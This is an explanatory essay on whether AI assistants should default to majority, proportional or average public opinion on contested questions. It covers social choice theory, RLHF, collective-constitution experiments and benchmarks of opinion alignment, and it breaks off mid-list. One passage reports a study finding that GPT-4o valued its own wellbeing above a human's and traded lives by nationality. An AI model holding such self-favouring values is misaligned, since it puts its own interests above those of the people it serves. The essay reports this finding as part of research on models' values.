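# Imitating the average person or matching public opinion as the default for AI systems

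## What would it mean for an AI to answer as the public would?

People ask AI assistants like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude some questions that have no agreed answer, such as how to reduce income inequality or whether a city should close more of its streets to cars. Often they don't indicate whose view they want. An assistant's default is what it says or does when nobody has specified a viewpoint.

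An assistant could base its default answers on public opinion in three ways. It could answer as an average person would, give the view with the most support, or vary its answers between conversations so that the share of answers giving each view roughly matches the share of people who hold it. These methods often lead to different answers, and on some questions one of them gives no answer.

Developers already use the word "default" in this sense. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for how its models should behave, describes defaults as "overridable starting points" that apply when neither the user nor the developer has stated a preference. Anthropic defines Claude's default behaviours as what the model does "absent specific instructions". One such default is giving balanced perspectives on controversial topics. Operators (the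 businesses that build products on Claude) can switch this off, for example to produce one-sided material for debate practice.

An assistant can't avoid having a default on contested questions. Declining to answer is itself a default, and somebody has to decide which topics it covers. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) goes further and argues that every political topic forces a system to take some kind of position, and that doing nothing does not make it neutral. This section needs only the weaker point that silence, a balanced summary and a direct opinion all have some effect on the person asking, and that an assistant will do one of them whether its developers chose it or it emerged from training.

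Making a model more intelligent will not remove the choice either. OpenAI observes that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, because there is an objective standard of success. Intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make between values.

### Three defaults on one question

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) imagine a survey that asks for the best way to reduce income inequality and offers four answers. The shares of support in the second column are the opinion distribution, and the people whose views they measure are the reference population. The other columns show how often an assistant would give each answer under two of the defaults.

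| Answer | Support | Majority default | Proportional default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the minimum wage | 55% | 100 times in 100 | 55 times in 100 |
| Expand access to education and job training | 20% | never | 20 times in 100 |
| Implement universal basic income | 15% | never | 15 times in 100 |
| Lower taxes on the wealthy to stimulate job creation | 10% | never | 10 times in 100 |

Under the majority default, the assistant recommends a higher minimum wage to everyone who asks. The word "majority" is slightly inaccurate, because the rule picks the most popular answer even if less than half the public supports it. If the shares had been 30, 25, 25 and 20 per cent, the assistant would still give the first answer every time, although 70 per cent of the public would prefer a different one.

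Under the proportional default, the assistant recommends the minimum wage in about 55 conversations out of 100 and tax cuts for the wealthy in about 10. Its answers match public opinion only across many conversations, so a user who asks once gets one answer and doesn't see the range of answers others get.

The gap between these two rules is widest near a tie. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider two answers, one supported by slightly more than half the population and the other by slightly less. A rule that picks the better-supported answer will always give the first, but if a few people change their minds, it will always give the second. Kim and colleagues criticise standard training methods for this, but the problem applies to the majority default however a developer implements it. Under the proportional default, the assistant's behaviour changes only as much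 as opinion does.

Under the average-person default, the assistant answers as a typical or median member of the population would. This default gives no clear answer here because the four options are separate policies with no natural order. Job training does not lie between the minimum wage and a basic income, so there is no middle position for the average person to hold. Saying that the average person favours the minimum wage because most people do is the same as applying the majority default.

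### Which average?

The word "average" is ambiguous. Suppose five people say how many weeks of paid parental leave the law should guarantee, and they answer 0, 0, 12, 18 and 70. The mean is 20 weeks, which nobody proposed. The median, the answer of the person in the middle, is 12, and the most common answer is 0. An assistant trying to speak for the average member of this group could defend any of the three.

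A mean requires numbers with meaningful distances between them, such as weeks, dollars or tax rates, while a median requires only answers that can be put in order. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, use the hypothetical question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets broadly (chosen by 50 per cent), expand them with exemptions (30 per cent) or keep current access (20 per cent). These answers run from more change to less. The most common answer is broad expansion, but the median falls on the border between that answer and expansion with exemptions, so one more respondent on either side would decide which of the two is the median.

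The mean of these answers depends on how they are numbered. Numbering them 1, 2 and 3 gives a mean of 1.7, a little short of expansion with exemptions, but this assumes that the two steps between answers are the same size, which the survey doesn't establish. If someone thinks that keeping current access is much further from the other two answers and scores it 10, the mean becomes 3.1. The "average" view has then moved past exemptions towards keeping current access, although nobody has changed their mind.

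When a question can only be answered yes or no, the median answer is also the most common one, so an assistant that imitates the average person by default gives the majority's answer. The mean is the percentage of people who answer yes. No individual could give "62 per cent yes" as their own answer, but an assistant could report the figure.

For unordered options such as the four policies on inequality, only the most common answer is left. There always is one, barring ties, but it depends on how the pollster divides up the possibilities. Suppose the survey had listed three different sizes of minimum-wage increase and the 55 per cent had split evenly among them. Each would have about 18 per cent, so the majority default would switch to education and job training, with 20. Under the proportional default, the assistant would still recommend some increase in the minimum wage 55 times in 100.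 The choice of groups matters more for real conversations than for surveys, because people write to assistants in free text, and someone has to sort the possible replies into groups before any of them can be the most common.

The typical individual, by contrast, is a whole person with views on many subjects. To find one, a researcher would have to decide how to measure the distance between two people's sets of opinions and then look for the person closest to everybody else. Such a person exists for any given measure, but the choice of measure may change who that is. Averaging question by question is easier, but it may produce a combination of views that few people hold.

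### Distributional pluralism and the random dictator

The proportional default is the only one of the three with an established formal definition in the research on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act on human intentions and values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call a model distributionally pluralistic with respect to a reference population $G$ if, for a given prompt $x$, the model is as likely to give response $y$ as the population is. In symbols,

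$$P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every response } y.$$

Wu and Bodhwani write the same condition as an approximate equality. They point out that surveys only estimate the right-hand side, so the target is uncertain.

Sorensen and colleagues define two other ways for a model to handle disagreement. Overton pluralism means that a model gives all the reasonable answers in one response. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it, so public opinion helps determine which answers are included but not how often each appears. Steerable pluralism means that a model can take on a particular viewpoint, such as a school of philosophy or the outlook of a national culture, when a user asks it to. It doesn't specify how the model should answer when no one has asked for a viewpoint.

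Anyone who wants to use distributional pluralism as a default for assistants should notice how cautiously Sorensen and colleagues put it forward. They present it as crucial for applications in which a model stands in for a population, such as piloting a survey or simulating a society. They also list several limits:

- A proportional model will give a common opinion often even if that opinion is harmful, although a prior filter for reasonableness might help.
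- Somebody must choose the population in advance, and for a general-purpose product like ChatGPT it is unclear who that should be.
- For many open-ended questions nobody has data on how often people give each answer.
- Randomness is unwelcome wherever an operator needs tight control over behaviour, as in customer support.

The lack of data on open-ended questions is probably the hardest of these problems to work around, because so much of what people ask is open-ended.

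In social choice theory, the study of rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision, the proportional rule has long been called a random dictatorship. It draws one person at random and adopts that person's first choice. If 55 per cent of the population put the minimum wage first, the rule selects the minimum wage with a probability of 55 per cent. Kim and colleagues define a random dictatorship as the rule under which each option's probability equals the share of the population that ranks it first. An assistant on the proportional default gives its answers with the same probabilities, though it doesn't draw an actual person.

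The comparison shows some features of the proportional default that the phrase "matching the public" tends to hide. Only first choices count, so someone who favours a basic income but would happily settle for job training has the same influence as someone who favours a basic income and detests every other option. The rule also gives nobody a reason to lie, a property known as strategyproofness, because a person's report matters only if they are drawn, and then they get what they asked for. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) adds that a single model can sometimes give every person the same welfare as the lottery would, provided that some model can produce the lottery's average outcome. A new person is drawn for each question, so an assistant may in effect speak for one citizen on wages and another on car-free streets.

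### What training already matches

Each stage of a language model's training pulls it towards a different kind of match with people. Developers first train a base model to predict what comes next in a vast quantity of text. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that this objective favours reproducing frequencies. If internet users follow a question with a certain answer a third of the time, the best prediction gives that answer a probability of about a third. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) liken a base model to a random dictatorship in which the voters are the people who wrote the training text, weighted by how much they wrote. A base model therefore starts with something like a proportional default, but one that gives prolific writers much more weight and excludes people who write nothing online.

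A base model continues text and is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers therefore train it further, and the product is a post-trained model, the kind that most people use. A standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Slocum and colleagues set out in three steps. Developers first show people pairs of responses and record which one each person prefers. They then fit a reward model, which assigns every response $y$ a score $r(y)$ so that

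$$P(\text{a rater prefers } y \text{ to } y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability: equal scores give one half, and a large lead gives nearly one. In the last step they adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

This procedure preserves disagreement among raters poorly. If 55 raters in 100 prefer one response and 45 prefer another, the reward model gives the first a slightly higher score, and the last step then pushes the language model towards the higher score. Slocum and colleagues prove that, at the penalty strengths developers usually choose, the model gives the favoured response far more often than its share of support would justify. They propose a modified penalty that can restore the proportions. The outcome resembles a majority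 default, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that with three options RLHF can favour one that a majority of raters do not put first.

### Opinions, behaviour and preferences about answers

"Matching people" can mean matching the opinions they state, the way they behave, or their preferences about how an AI should answer, and these can conflict. RLHF raters, for example, report which response they would rather get from an assistant, not their own views on the minimum wage.

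Surveys collect stated opinions, and the three defaults are easiest to define for these. Behaviour includes what people write, click on and say when a subject comes up. Plenty of people with firm opinions on abortion would change the subject if a stranger asked about it, and an assistant that imitated them faithfully would do so too. Wu and Bodhwani warn against inferring opinions from behaviour, since people may engage with things they don't endorse. For example, they may read an article to the end because it annoys them.

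Some studies test which AI answers people prefer. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate responses to each of several prompts where the ideal behaviour might be subjective. Their rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time with those of a model that applied OpenAI's written rules. OpenAI acknowledges that some disagreements among participants reflect divides where "no single default will satisfy everyone". Participants could rank only the four responses they were shown, but they also explained their choices and wrote their own scoring criteria. OpenAI used the rankings, explanations and criteria when it proposed changes to its rules.

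People who hold a strong opinion do not necessarily want an assistant to voice it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines neutrality by whether people on both sides approve of a response, and tests the idea in a large US user study. Replacing responses that suited one side with balanced ones lowered approval by less than 10 per cent, even on highly contentious issues. Average approval on each side still rarely rose above 0.70, so "broad approval" should not be read as enthusiasm. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* acknowledges that some people may prefer models that express a political opinion. Even so, a developer trying to give the public the assistant it wants might well end up with balanced summaries, which are not one of the three defaults.

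### Predicting an opinion and voicing it

If a user asks what most people think about income inequality, the assistant can reply that 55 per cent favour a higher minimum wage, and the user can check this against a survey. But a user who asks for the best way to reduce inequality wants an answer about inequality, not public opinion. If the assistant says "increase the minimum wage" because 55 per cent of people favour it, it is presenting a prediction about the public as its own advice, and a survey can't show whether that advice is right.

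Much of the research on matching public opinion concerns prediction. Social scientists want to know whether a model can stand in for survey respondents, which requires it to reproduce the distribution of opinions accurately, including prejudices and errors. Success shows that the model has information about what people think, but not whether it should adopt those opinions when a user asks for its own answer.

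The distinction also affects how to read a measurement. Researchers can look at the probability a model assigns to each option, count many sampled answers, or ask the model to estimate the percentages. Wu and Bodhwani caution against treating these different quantities as interchangeable. A model could correctly estimate the shares at 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent and still recommend a higher minimum wage in every conversation.

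## Why might public opinion make a good default?

Whoever sets an assistant's default influences what many people hear about contested questions. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* cites a survey estimate that about one in five Americans asks ChatGPT about politics, and a handful of companies decide how ChatGPT and its rivals reply. Supporters of a default based on public opinion want to move some of that power to the public. They make four arguments, which don't all favour the same default: the people a system affects should have a say in it, developers need restraining, outsiders can check a public target, and public opinion would screen out strange or extreme values.

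### A say for the people affected

Most people accept that those who must live under a law should have some part in making it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) extends this principle to language models. It describes a growing consensus that developers alone should not decide how models behave, and it points out that models learn from text by huge numbers of people who have no meaningful say over the finished system.

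The legitimacy argument supports the majority default if having a say means majority rule, as it usually does for laws, because a country can have only one minimum wage. An assistant can recommend different policies in different conversations, so it doesn't need to choose just one. Under the majority default, the 45 per cent of people in the income inequality survey who did not choose a higher minimum wage have no influence on the assistant, whereas the proportional default gives everyone the same small influence. Someone who thinks that legitimacy requires fair representation should therefore prefer the proportional default.

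The average-person default also has a claim to legitimacy, but only where the possible answers can be put in order. Suppose people vote on weeks of parental leave, and each prefers whichever proposal is closer to their own figure. The median proposal would then win a head-to-head vote against any other. An assistant that gave the median answer would therefore give one that no majority would vote to replace.

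### Restraint on developers

A developer with no outside standard can change a model's politics over a weekend. Political Wire's *Musk’s AI Model Updated to Be More ‘Politically Incorrect’* (2025) relays a report by The Verge that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was given new instructions to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Free Systems notes that Musk had vowed to make Grok politically neutral but pushed through hasty changes that led it to adopt a range of extreme views.

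If xAI had committed to matching public opinion, anyone could have pointed to those instructions as a breach. All three defaults restrain a developer in this way, but the majority default is easier to manipulate, because a developer who chooses how to divide up the possible answers can sometimes choose which one wins. The developer would gain nothing by doing this under the proportional default.

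### A target that outsiders can check

It is easier to test whether a model matches public opinion than whether it is fair or objective, because people disagree about what fairness and objectivity require. To test for a match with public opinion, an auditor can ask the model a survey question repeatedly and compare its answers with the survey's results.

The majority default is the easiest to check, since a few answers will usually show whether the assistant sticks to the most popular view. For the proportional default, an auditor needs roughly 400 answers to each question to estimate a share near one half to within 5 percentage points. The survey also has to be recent. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that many of the teams OpenAI funded to experiment with public input found that opinion changed frequently, even from one day to the next.

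Surveys can check other defaults as well. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes asking people on each side of an issue whether an answer fairly represents their view. A developer would then choose the answer with the highest level of approval that all sides can reach at once. The result would probably be a balanced summary, and a survey could check it as well as it could check a match with majority opinion. So although being easy to check is a reason to use surveys, it is a weak reason to make an assistant repeat their findings.

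### Protection against strange values

Models can acquire values that nobody seems to have chosen. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, and used the answers to work out how much each model valued each outcome. OpenAI's GPT-4o was willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

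It is hard to imagine any public endorsing those exchange rates. But they come from forced choices with one-letter answers, and the same model may deny such preferences if asked directly. When Mazeika and colleagues posed open-ended questions, the largest models' answers matched the outcome with the highest measured value only a little over 60 per cent of the time. The measured values seem to predict a model's answers in conversation, but imperfectly.

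The majority default filters out eccentric views better than the proportional one, because an AI following it never voices a fringe opinion. A median also ignores how far out the extremes are, unlike a mean. So a developer who wants protection from fringe opinions has to give up some of the fair representation that made the proportional default attractive. None of these defaults protects against an extreme view that is popular, unless majorities tend to be right, which is a separate claim.

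### Election results and a simulated assembly

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a co-author of *Utility Engineering*, told WIRED in February 2025 that election results would be a good default for steering models' views. An election has advantages over an opinion poll because it follows a public campaign and its rules are known in advance. But the proposal could mean either a majority default or a proportional one. If one candidate wins by 50 per cent to 48, an assistant with a majority default would lean towards the winner in every conversation, while one with a proportional default would divide its answers almost evenly.

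An election also decides who holds office without showing what voters think about each issue. Someone may vote for a candidate because of the economy and disagree with that candidate about abortion. To get an answer about car-free streets from an election result, a developer would have to infer what the voters meant, which would bring back some of the discretion that the proposal was supposed to remove.

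*Utility Engineering* itself tests a different source of public values. A citizens' assembly is a group of people, picked by lot to resemble the population, who meet to consider a public question. Mazeika and colleagues simulated one in two stages:

1. For each of 12,746 questions about which of two outcomes is preferable, they drew six citizen profiles from US census data. The profiles gave age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state. The researchers then assigned each citizen a party at random, with Democrat and Republican equally likely.
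2. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, played each of the six citizens and voted for one outcome.

They then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the votes. If a share $p$ of the citizens chose outcome A over outcome B, training penalised the model by

$$-p\log P(A) - (1-p)\log P(B),$$

where $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are the model's probabilities of choosing each outcome. The penalty is smallest when $P(A) = p$. If four citizens out of six preferred A, the ideal model would choose A two thirds of the time, so the method trains towards a proportional default.

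The model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2 per cent of the test questions before training and 90.6 per cent afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues also report a visible reduction in political bias. The model was trained to match the proportion of the assembly that chose each answer, but the accuracy test measured only agreement with the majority, so the score doesn't show whether the model learned those proportions.

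The score may also look more impressive than it is, because six votes are a noisy measure of a divided population. If 60 per cent of the simulated public favoured A, six random citizens would produce a majority for A only about 54 per cent of the time, a tie 28 per cent and a majority for B 18 per cent. A model could hardly reach 90.6 per cent agreement if many questions were that close. Most of the comparisons were probably lopsided, either because the outcomes were not very contentious (the examples range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth) or because one model played every citizen and gave similar answers.

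The assembly is weak evidence for the legitimacy argument, since no member of the public took part. The simulated citizens didn't debate either, so the exercise was closer to a poll of six invented people. The researchers' own judgement also shaped the votes, because they instructed Democratic citizens not to assume far-left ideologies and Republican citizens not to assume moderate ones, which treats the two parties differently. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48* describes the result as better alignment with "broadly accepted social values", which is more than the experiment can establish. The newsletter does also call the question of whose values to encode a critical open problem. The experiment does show that developers could train a model towards a real distribution of votes if they had one.

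### When the public writes the rules

Huang and colleagues, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, invited 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on principles for training a model, instead of writing all the principles themselves. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and train a model towards responses that fit it. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and geography, but the team screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI.

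Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. The team supplied 21 example statements, and participants added 1,127 of their own and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive statements, which left 275.

To choose among them, Huang and colleagues did not simply count votes. Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement $s$ then received a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated rates of agreement in groups A and B:

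$$\text{GAC}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid A, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid B, s).$$

If 90 per cent of the larger group and 30 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 69 per cent of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.27. A statement with 65 per cent support in each group is less popular overall but scores 0.42. The lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored about 0.72, which requires roughly 85 per cent agreement in each group if both agree equally.

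*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as involving "a kind of rule by the majority". This is true in that the remaining 15 per cent could still lose, but the threshold was far higher than a bare majority, and a large group could not outvote a small one that strongly disagreed. Such a rule works only if people agree a good deal. They mostly agreed on how a chatbot should behave, and the median statement scored 0.70.

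The team trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models performed about equally well on mathematics and language tests, and the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions the team measured.

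The political results make it harder to defend the three defaults on grounds of legitimacy. On OpinionQA, a test built from US opinion surveys, the public's model matched the opinions of every political group less closely than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public's model more often declined to give subjective opinions, probably as a result of the principles about impartiality. The rules Americans had approved for the assistant made its answers less like their own opinions. The same model was more likely to answer contested questions that evidence can settle, such as whether the moon landing was faked.

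OpenAI consulted a more international group in its 2025 survey, in which about 1,000 people ranked candidate responses. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, and the company looked for differences between the two rankings. Most of the differences concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

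OpenAI then used the disagreements to propose rule changes in two ways. In one, a model searched for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. This caught subtleties the automated method missed, such as how participants wanted a model to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent.

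OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI explains that participants judged individual answers without having to consider wider risks, such as large-scale political persuasion. This is a reasonable ground for caution, but it means that participants gave advice, which OpenAI was free to decline. The company also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

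### What developers have adopted instead

The published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest a different approach from all three defaults. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in the February 2025 version, which include assuming an objective point of view and not facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views. Under the Spec, a model should also generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which is a form of steerable pluralism. Anthropic's default for Claude is to give balanced perspectives on controversial topics. Following such rules requires information about which positions people seriously hold, but a model doesn't have to favour the most popular one or mention each in proportion to its support.

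Public opinion affects these rules earlier, when companies write and revise them. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says that public feedback is one reason the Model Spec has changed since 2024, and that collective alignment should help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves.

What the public wants from a default is less certain. OpenAI's participants largely agreed with its principles on objectivity and fairness, and Huang and colleagues' participants wrote similar principles themselves. In the US user study described earlier, people approved of balanced answers almost as much as answers that favoured their side. These results suggest that many people would accept an assistant that takes no side. But neither OpenAI nor Huang and colleagues asked participants to choose between an assistant that voices the majority's view, one that shares their own view and one that voices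 neither.

Another option is to let users decide. Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes an experimental app where users pick an ideological lens from a menu, so the model doesn't have to guess their politics. The app still begins with a "neutral" answer, so someone had to choose a default for people who haven't picked a lens.

### Why a poll differs from a vote

The legitimacy argument relies for much of its force on a comparison with democratic elections, but opinion polls lack several things that make elections legitimate. Before an election, candidates criticise each other and voters have weeks to think. Afterwards, the winners must answer for what they do and eventually face the voters again, while legal rights protect the losers. A poll respondent may spend a few seconds on a question they have never considered, and nobody is accountable for the result.

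Respondents to ordinary surveys also haven't agreed to let their answers govern anything. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, told their participants that the votes would produce rules for training a chatbot. A developer who trained an assistant on existing polls would be treating answers people gave for other purposes as votes on how the assistant should behave.

Polls have an advantage over most ballots because they can record how strongly people feel. In a follow-up to its survey, for example, OpenAI asked participants to rate possible features of an answer from −10 to 10. The three defaults discard this information if they count only which answer each person chose.

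Even a real vote would not justify letting the majority decide everything. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, warns against a "homogenizing" idea of democracy, in which a majority treats anyone who disagrees as illegitimate. He thinks democracy at its best weighs the wishes of very different people. On this view, calling the majority default democratic misunderstands the purpose of democracy.

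The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that how people arrive at an AI system's principles matters more than finding the one true moral theory. Huang and colleagues summarise his aim as finding principles that people widely regard as fair, through a process that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. People who disagree about morality may still accept the outcome of such a process. Adding up opinions doesn't guarantee a fair process, because whoever picks the questions, the possible answers and the population to survey can give one side an advantage.

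Citizens' assemblies with real members are one candidate for a fairer process. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that they are well suited to working out what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted accordingly. It argues that they should not make decisions that depend on technical expertise, sensitive information or a rapid response to an emergency. An assembly could write a rule for how assistants should handle contested questions, though it could not vote on every question that users ask.

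An imperfect public mandate may be better than a private one. Fair procedures take time, and an assistant needs some default in the meantime. A thousand people voting online are an imperfect sample of the public, but a better one than a few employees of one company. This argument is persuasive where the alternative is a developer acting on its own politics, as with Grok. It is weaker if the developer also runs the consultation, because the developer can then apply its own judgement when choosing the questions and deciding which results to adopt. OpenAI concedes that a heavily automated process may not provide enough legitimacy. Huang and colleagues came closer to a real mandate, since an outside organisation helped to run the process and a fixed formula did most of the selecting, but the public's constitution governed only an experimental model.

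## How closely do today's models match public opinion?

Researchers have given models the same multiple-choice questions that pollsters give people. On questions that divide the public, a post-trained model tends to give the same answer nearly every time. This looks more like the majority default than the proportional one, but the model's answer is not always the public's most common answer.

### From a survey question to a distance

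Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, uses a question from a Pew Research Center poll about how much priority the US federal government should give to increasing education spending for the sake of future generations. In round figures, 54 per cent of respondents called this a top priority, 34 per cent called it important but not a top priority, 8 per cent called it a lower priority, and 4 per cent said it should not be done.

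A researcher gives the model the same question, with the answers lettered A to D, and works out how often the model would give each one. There are three common methods:

- Read the token probabilities. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researcher looks up the probabilities of A, B, C and D and rescales them to add up to 100 per cent.
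- Sample repeatedly. The researcher asks the question many times and counts the answers, or asks for a run of, say, 30 answers in one reply.
- Ask for the percentages. The model writes down what share of people it thinks would choose each answer.

Only the stated percentages are a prediction about other people. Token probabilities and repeated samples show how the model itself answers.

The last step is to calculate how far the model's shares are from the survey's. The simplest measure, total variation, is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the survey. If a model always answered "a top priority", 46 per cent of its answers would have to change, so its distance would be 0.46.

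Jensen–Shannon distance compares each of the two distributions with their average. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. It does not depend on the order of the answers, so it suits unordered options such as the four policies on income inequality.

Wasserstein distance does take order into account. Imagine everyone standing on a line with four marks, one for each answer. The distance is the least walking, on average, that would turn one distribution into the other. If everyone starts at "a top priority", then 34 per cent must walk one step, 8 per cent two steps and 4 per cent three steps:

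$$0.34 \times 1 + 0.08 \times 2 + 0.04 \times 3 = 0.62 \text{ steps.}$$

Dividing by 3, the largest possible distance, gives 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how four imaginary models would score on this question.

| How the model answers | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "a top priority" | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Always "important, but not a top priority" | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
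| Always "should not be done" | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Each answer equally often | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

Which model comes closest to the public depends on the measure. The model that picks at random is closer by total variation and Jensen–Shannon distance, because it sometimes gives the answers that 46 per cent of people chose. The model that always says "a top priority" is closer by Wasserstein distance, because most of the people who disagree with it chose an answer only one step away.

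A model that followed the majority default perfectly would be in the first row, and every measure gives it a distance above 0. So these distances test for the proportional default. To test for the majority default, a researcher must check whether the model's most likely answer is also the public's most popular one.

### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) established the method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls, with the answers of the US public as a whole and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. They used token probabilities to measure how nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs answered these questions. Their main test measured the models' default opinions, since it didn't tell the models whose view to take.

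None of the models matched the public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the overall public than any model was. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

Training on human feedback changed which groups OpenAI's models resembled. The base models were closest to people who were moderate, Protestant or Catholic, and on lower incomes. The models trained on human feedback were closest to people who were liberal, well educated and on high incomes. Santurkar and colleagues point out that this second group resembles the raters OpenAI had described, who were mostly young and had college degrees. The raters may therefore have influenced the models' views, but AI21's model trained on human feedback stayed close to the base models, so such training doesn't always cause the shift.

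The newest OpenAI model in the study, text-davinci-003, also lost nearly all variety in its answers. It typically gave one answer to a question a probability above 99 per cent, as it did for approval of Joe Biden. Its answers were close to the most common views of liberals and moderates, so in effect it defaulted to the majority view of only part of the public.

In the same year, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the approach to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, combines Pew's international surveys with the World Values Survey. They also found that models put most of their probability on a few answers when people's answers were more spread out. These findings don't settle which country's opinions a model should match.

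### Results from 2025 and 2026

Opinion is often divided on these questions. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a version of GlobalOpinionQA with 28,763 combinations of country and question, covering 131 countries. In 56.8 per cent of these combinations, no answer had more than 60 per cent support.

Wu and colleagues tested four small open-weight models (ones anyone can download), including Mistral-7B and Qwen3-14B, and told them only which country to answer for. The average Jensen–Shannon distance from the real answers was between 0.32 and 0.42. On questions where people were divided, the models put too much probability on one answer, which they call "majority-default collapse". The name is a little misleading because the definition doesn't require that answer to be the most popular one.

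Some of this concentration may come from the test itself. Wu and colleagues used a very low temperature, 0.1, a setting that concentrates a model's probabilities on its likeliest answers. But their own method, which averages many imagined perspectives from different demographic groups, used the same temperature and still reduced the distance to between 0.27 and 0.29, so temperature can't explain the whole mismatch.

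Jo's test comes closer to measuring a true default, because the model received the question with no country or persona. The average Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA was 0.22. After Jo trained the model on survey answers, it fell to 0.13 on questions the model hadn't seen. The model, Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, is tiny by current standards, so the result is better evidence of what training can do than of how the assistants people use behave.

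*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tested three larger models by asking them to answer as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. Alignment was measured as 1 minus the scaled Wasserstein distance, and the models' token probabilities scored between 0.77 and 0.80. These scores are not as high as they sound, because in the education example a model that always gave the same answer would score 0.79.

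Liu and colleagues also compared each model's most likely answer with the public's most popular one. They gave 1 for an exact match and partial credit for a near miss, and the models averaged between 0.75 and 0.81. The models usually choose the most popular answer or one close to it, but a developer who wanted a strict majority default could not rely on them to identify the most popular answer.

Liu and colleagues measured the spread of answers using entropy, scaled so that 0 means every answer is the same and 1 means all answers are equally common. Across three survey datasets, people averaged 0.75. Six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4-Flash, averaged 0.32. GPT-4.1 was the furthest from the human average and V4-Flash was the closest.

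A model can give several different answers and still show less spread than people do. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), recent open-weight models answered a psychology questionnaire with a five-point scale. Without a persona, they chose the midpoint 60 per cent of the time and one of the two ends otherwise, never the second or fourth point. The entropy of their answers was 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for real people and a maximum of 2.32. Few people fill in a questionnaire this way, but someone who saw only the average answer might take it for that of a typical person with moderate views.

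None of these studies tests a 2026 flagship such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on OpinionQA or GlobalOpinionQA. The nearest evidence concerns other subjects:

- *CogGym* (2026) compares models with people in experiments on human cognition. On text tasks, the answers of Claude Opus 4.7 diverged from people's by 0.10, compared with 0.05 for a human reference group and 0.28 for random answers.
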